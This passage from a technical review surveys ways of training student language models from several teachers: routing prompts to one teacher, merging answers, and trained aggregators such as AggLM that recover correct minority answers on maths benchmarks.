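Like voting on claims, these criteria should protect answers with unusual phrasing, but they are less fair to a valid answer that takes a different approach from the reference. If the reference contains a mistake, the criteria may reward it. Training also reduces the differences between attempts that merging depends on. As the model improved, its attempts became more alike, until merging them produced references only slightly better than a single attempt.

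### Sending each prompt to one teacher

A developer with several teachers can choose one teacher for each prompt instead of combining answers. Li and colleagues' tests of three models, each best at one of general knowledge, code and maths, show why this can work. Merging answers from the best mixed pool averaged 60.0% over the three subjects, while merging six answers from the right specialist for each subject averaged 62.7%.

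*Multilingual Arbitrage* (Odumakinde, D'souza and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to choose a teacher when prompts come in different languages. Fixed routing uses the teacher that the developer believes is best for each language. Reward-based routing collects an answer from every teacher and keeps the one a reward model scores highest, which is the same as best-of-N. Learned routing uses a small model that reads only the prompt and predicts which teacher's answer would earn the highest reward. Only that teacher answers, which cuts the number of generated answers by a factor of nine in the paper's experiments.

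An 8-billion-parameter student was trained on 10,000 prompts in each of seven languages, and GPT-4 compared its answers with those of students that had learned from a single teacher. Reward-based routing improved win rates by 56.5% on average and learned routing by 25.6%. These percentages appear to measure how many more comparisons the student won than it lost. Against the best single teacher, reward-based routing improved win rates by 28.1%. Some of the learned router's gain may come from length, since its student wrote 68% more tokens on average than the single-teacher students, and automatic judges often favour longer answers.

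Routing doesn't penalise an answer for being rare. If the router picks the only teacher that answers correctly, the student learns that answer in the teacher's own words, however unusual. But a learned router chooses a teacher before any answer exists, so it can't detect that a usually reliable teacher is wrong this time. If the model that wrote R1 has a good record in physics, the student learns that the pond rises. The developer also never finds out that other teachers would have disagreed.

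The best answer may also depend on the student. The router in *Find Your Optimal Teacher* (2025) accounts for both the quality of a teacher's answer and how easily the student can learn from it, because answers that are too hard for a student make training inefficient. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) addresses the narrower problem of choosing among answers already known to be correct. Such criteria could work against unusual but valid phrasing if it is harder for the student to learn. Miranda and colleagues found that a teacher's size didn't reliably predict how well its students did. They suggest that developers with no better information use a teacher from the same model family as the student, provided that it is good at the language in question.

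The choice between routing and merging depends partly on how much computation each needs. With five teachers, Fusion-of-N generates six answers per prompt and the judge has to read five of them, while learned routing generates one. Odumakinde and colleagues found best-of-N clearly better than learned routing, and Khairi and colleagues found merging only slightly better than best-of-N for training students. So most of the benefit of the extra computation seems to come from having all the teachers answer, and merging matters most where the teachers' knowledge differs, as it did on the geography questions.

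## An aggregator trained to recover correct minority answers

A judge model can also learn to merge answers by training on problems with known solutions. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a small model, AggLM, to find the right answer even when most of the solutions it reads are wrong. They did not train a student model on AggLM's output, so their results cover only its use at test time.

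### Hard and easy sets

AggLM starts out as Qwen3-1.7B, a reasoning model with 1.7 billion parameters. The same model also writes the solutions that AggLM reads, so each pool comes from a single model. The training works as follows:

1. Take a maths problem with a known answer from a collection of about 40,000.
2. Sample 128 solutions and divide them into 16 sets of eight.
3. Label a set hard if its most common answer is wrong, and easy if it is right.
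4. Keep every hard set but only some of the easy ones.
5. Have AggLM read the problem and the eight solutions, then write a solution of its own.
6. Give it a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known one, and 0 otherwise.

The prompt tells the model that any, all or none of the solutions may be correct, and instructs it to correct mistakes, fill gaps and combine useful ideas.

If the known answer to the pond puzzle is "falls", the seven-answer pool is an easy set and the five-answer pool is a hard one. Repeating the most common answer in the hard set gets no reward. Training uses GRPO with eight attempts per set, so if only one attempt answers "falls", the update makes that attempt more likely and the other seven less likely. With majority labels, "rises" would have been rewarded for the same pool.

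If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that set. Zhao and colleagues add easy sets partly for this reason. But without filtering, easy sets would outnumber hard ones 2.7 to 1, and the model could earn most of the rewards by following the majority.

The paper describes the 50% of easy sets used in the main version both as half of all the easy sets and as one easy set for every two hard sets. The reported total of 446,220 training sets fits the first description better.

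### What training added

The test problems came from two years each of AIME and HMMT, another competition for high-school students, with 30 problems per exam. These are the percentages solved with eight solutions per set:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single solution | 50.9 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| Majority vote | 67.9 | 45.9 | 29.0 | 26.7 |
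| Best-of-N, 72B reward model | 56.6 | 40.4 | 29.6 | 22.0 |
| Untrained aggregator | 63.6 | 44.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| AggLM | 70.7 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.1 |
| Any right solution | 76.5 | 61.4 | 36.7 | 44.3 |

On AIME 2025, the vote fell 15.5 points short of always picking a correct solution when there was one. AggLM closed about a quarter of that gap, leaving 11.4 points. On the other exams, it closed between 30% and 57% of the gap.

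Additional maths training doesn't fully explain the gain. When Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to solve the same problems by itself, its single-solution accuracy on AIME 2025 rose only from 35.7% to 37.2%.

AggLM also helped with solutions from the larger Qwen3-8B, although it had never trained on them. It beat the vote by 8.4 points on HMMT 2024 but by only 1.0 on AIME 2025.

The reward model did worse than voting on three of the four exams. But when Qwen3-1.7B wrote its solutions with its reasoning mode off, best-of-N beat voting in seven of eight comparisons, using two reward models on four exams. Single solutions were right only 3% to 12% of the time in this setting, and voting is less effective when correct answers are that rare. AggLM still did best on every exam, but its lead over the untrained aggregator shrank to between 0.7 and 2.0 points.

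### Why the mix matters

Zhao and colleagues repeated the training with different numbers of easy sets. These are averages over the four exams, on which a majority vote scores 42.4:

| Easy sets, relative to hard ones | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No training | 41.5 |
| None (hard sets only) | 41.7 |
| 5% | 45.7 |
| 50% | 46.5 |
| 270% (all of them) | 43.0 |

Training on hard sets alone gained almost nothing and lowered the score on HMMT 2024. The researchers attribute this to sparse rewards, but that can't be the whole explanation, because adding one easy set for every twenty hard ones recovered most of the gain while hardly changing how often the model earns no reward. Perhaps the few easy sets also stop the model from learning that the most common answer is always wrong.

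### Minorities recovered and majorities overturned

The AggLM paper compares AggLM with voting according to how many votes the most common answer received, but it doesn't count how often AggLM recovered a correct minority answer or overturned a correct majority. AggLM's advantage was largest when the votes were scattered, and the two methods did about equally well when most solutions agreed. The second group includes cases where two solutions give the right answer and six give the same wrong one, so there is little evidence that AggLM can recover the right answer.

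The paper also includes two successful examples. In one, the problem was to count the amounts of money for which a simple coin-choosing rule works. Only one of the eight solutions gave the correct answer, 610, and AggLM picked it over answers such as 950. In the other, all eight solutions were wrong, and AggLM worked out the correct answer, 510, although it nearly switched to the 508 that one of them gave. Both examples were chosen to show success, so we can't infer from them how often this happens.

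Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025) come closer to giving a count in *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*. Their Sample Set Aggregator (SSA) is a similar model, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, that reads five solutions from one larger model. It is also trained with a reward for the right answer, but without balancing hard and easy sets. The largest version averaged 56.1 over five maths benchmarks, compared with 49.7 for majority vote and 59.7 for always picking a right solution when there was one.

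When the right answer was in the pool, SSA gave it 97% of the time on grade-school problems and 81% on olympiad problems. These figures include problems where the majority was right, so they don't show how often SSA recovered a correct minority answer. SSA also got 4.9% of the olympiad problems right when no solution seemed to contain the answer. Inspection showed that in most such cases across the benchmarks, a solution did contain the answer, but in a format the script couldn't read. So part of SSA's advantage over voting comes from reading answers in unusual formats.

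The clearest breakdown is for an untrained aggregator. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, gave a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model sets of four solutions and sorted the results by how many were right. As a control, the same model solved each problem again without seeing any solutions. The problems came from AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025:

| Right solutions in the set | Aggregator | Fresh attempt | Vote |
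| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 15.5 | 27.7 | 0.0 |
| One | 67.2 | 43.0 | 15.6 |
| Two or more | 88.7 | 59.7 | 96.0 |

When only one answer was right, the aggregator found it about two thirds of the time. It may have done so in some cases by solving the problem again, since a fresh attempt succeeded 43% of the time. The vote's lead in the last row could be due to chance. At face value, the aggregator gains 51.6 points over voting on sets with one right solution and loses 7.3 on sets with two or more. It therefore beats the vote overall unless sets with two or more right solutions are over seven times as common as sets with one.

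When every solution was wrong, reading them did more harm than good. Reading solutions may also have hurt AggLM. It scored 30.0 on AIME 2024 when it read the solutions written without reasoning, while Qwen3-1.7B scored 50.9 on the same exam when it reasoned through the problems on its own.

### Reading the reasoning or counting the answers

An aggregator can earn rewards by checking the solutions or by relying on their final answers, but only checking will recover a correct answer that most of the pool contradicts. When Qi and colleagues cut the last tenth of each solution, which usually contains the final answer, SSA's average fell from 56.1 to 34.5, below the 45.5 that a single uncut solution scored. The average fell less, to 47.1, for a version that had first learned to imitate written comparisons of the solutions. Training on sets of eight solutions instead of five didn't help SSA, and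 the researchers suspect that more repeated answers made it rely on the majority answer.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, tested this more directly with pools of eight solutions from five different models. They took pools in which most solutions were right, then swapped the final answers so that the most common answer was wrong, without changing the reasoning. Accuracy fell by up to 64 points for an aggregator trained with reinforcement learning, using a prompt much like AggLM's.

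On sets with at most three correct solutions, this aggregator averaged 22.0 over ten benchmarks, while an untrained one scored 25.8 and majority vote 22.7. This conflicts with AggLM's results, but the training data may explain the difference. Wu and colleagues filtered their training data to favour sets with mostly wrong solutions, and the AggLM experiments suggest that too few easy sets can remove the benefit of training. The mixed pools could also be harder to judge than pools from one model.

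The paper's own method, TTT-Consolidate, scored 35.4 on the same sets, and swapping the final answers lowered its score by only 5 to 17 points. For each problem, it briefly trains a small, temporary set of added weights to reproduce all eight solutions, including any with wrong answers, then answers without the solutions in the prompt. This works only because an earlier training phase, which uses solutions from stronger models, prepares the added weights to learn something useful from the eight solutions. Without that phase, accuracy on AIME 2026 was 6.7 instead of 30.0.

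### Training the solver along with the aggregator

AggLM can do little if all eight solutions make the same mistake. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) therefore train one model both to write solutions and to aggregate them. The reward for writing solutions depends on whether any in a group is right, which encourages variety, while the reward for aggregating depends on whether the model's own final answer is right. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes training one model on both kinds of prompt, but with solutions from a fixed copy of the model.

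The joint method, ParaGator, averaged 61.4 on three maths competitions after aggregation, starting from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. AggLM's method scored 56.9 from the same model, which scored 51.4 without further training. On science problems, rewarding each solution separately worked slightly better than rewarding the group.

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of repeated aggregation can't exceed the share of problems for which at least one of four initial solutions is correct. This held for the untrained models they plotted, but not for all their trained ones. In one experiment, a model trained with AggLM's method averaged 31.5 after three rounds of aggregation, although at least one of four initial solutions was correct only 27.4% of the time. Several rounds may draw on more than four solutions, and the model can also solve a problem from scratch.

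### From aggregator to student

None of these studies trains a lasting student on a trained aggregator's answers. Zhao and colleagues leave that for future work, but they did train one model on both solving and aggregating. It aggregated almost as well as AggLM, but learning to aggregate hardly improved its solving. Its single solutions scored 38.9 on AIME 2025, compared with 37.2 for a model trained only to solve.

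The closest evidence comes from the self-training experiments of Jayalath and colleagues, which used a merging model with no special training. Single answers from their student models matched or beat merged answers while using a ninth of the computation at test time. A better aggregator might supply better references for self-training.

An aggregator trained on maths problems with known answers could label similar problems without known answers. This could reduce how often training rewards incorrect answers, a common error with majority labels. *TRUER* (2026) reports that in one run using majority labels on MATH-500, 82% of the wrong rewards near the end of training went to incorrect answers. But on problems as hard as AIME 2025, half of AggLM's labels would still be wrong, compared with 54% of majority-vote labels.

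### Questions without an answer key

The skill doesn't seem to transfer well to other subjects by itself. On MMLU-Pro, the largest SSA scored 39.8 and a majority vote scored 49.2. The version first trained to imitate written comparisons scored 50.4 there, but on TruthfulQA it scored 63.9, below the vote's 66.2.

Training an aggregator on free text would require a different source of rewards. Aggarwal and colleagues tested one, though only for training a model that answers alone. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on 18,774 student answers that a larger model had labelled right or wrong. The judge's grades then served as rewards for training a 1.7-billion-parameter student on maths problems. Without access to the known answers, the judge raised the student's average from 35.2 to 43.4, about the same as the 43.2 the student reached when the judge had them. With an ordinary reward model,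 the student reached 36.1 at best.

The developer would also need hard sets, which are difficult to identify when nobody knows which answers are right. The developer could start with questions that have a known verdict but invite a free-text explanation, such as the pond puzzle. A judge given the verdict that the water level falls can reward F3 and F4 despite their wording, and can sort pools into hard and easy sets by meaning. Taking answers from several models would expose the aggregator to more kinds of mistake. Keeping some questions out of training would let the developer count directly how many correct minority answers the aggregator recovers and how many majorities it overturns.

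Requests for advice often have no single correct answer. A developer could have an expert write a good answer to a question that models usually handle badly, and place it among the models' own answers. The reward would still depend on a judge recognising that the expert's answer is better, and the judge may share the models' misconception.
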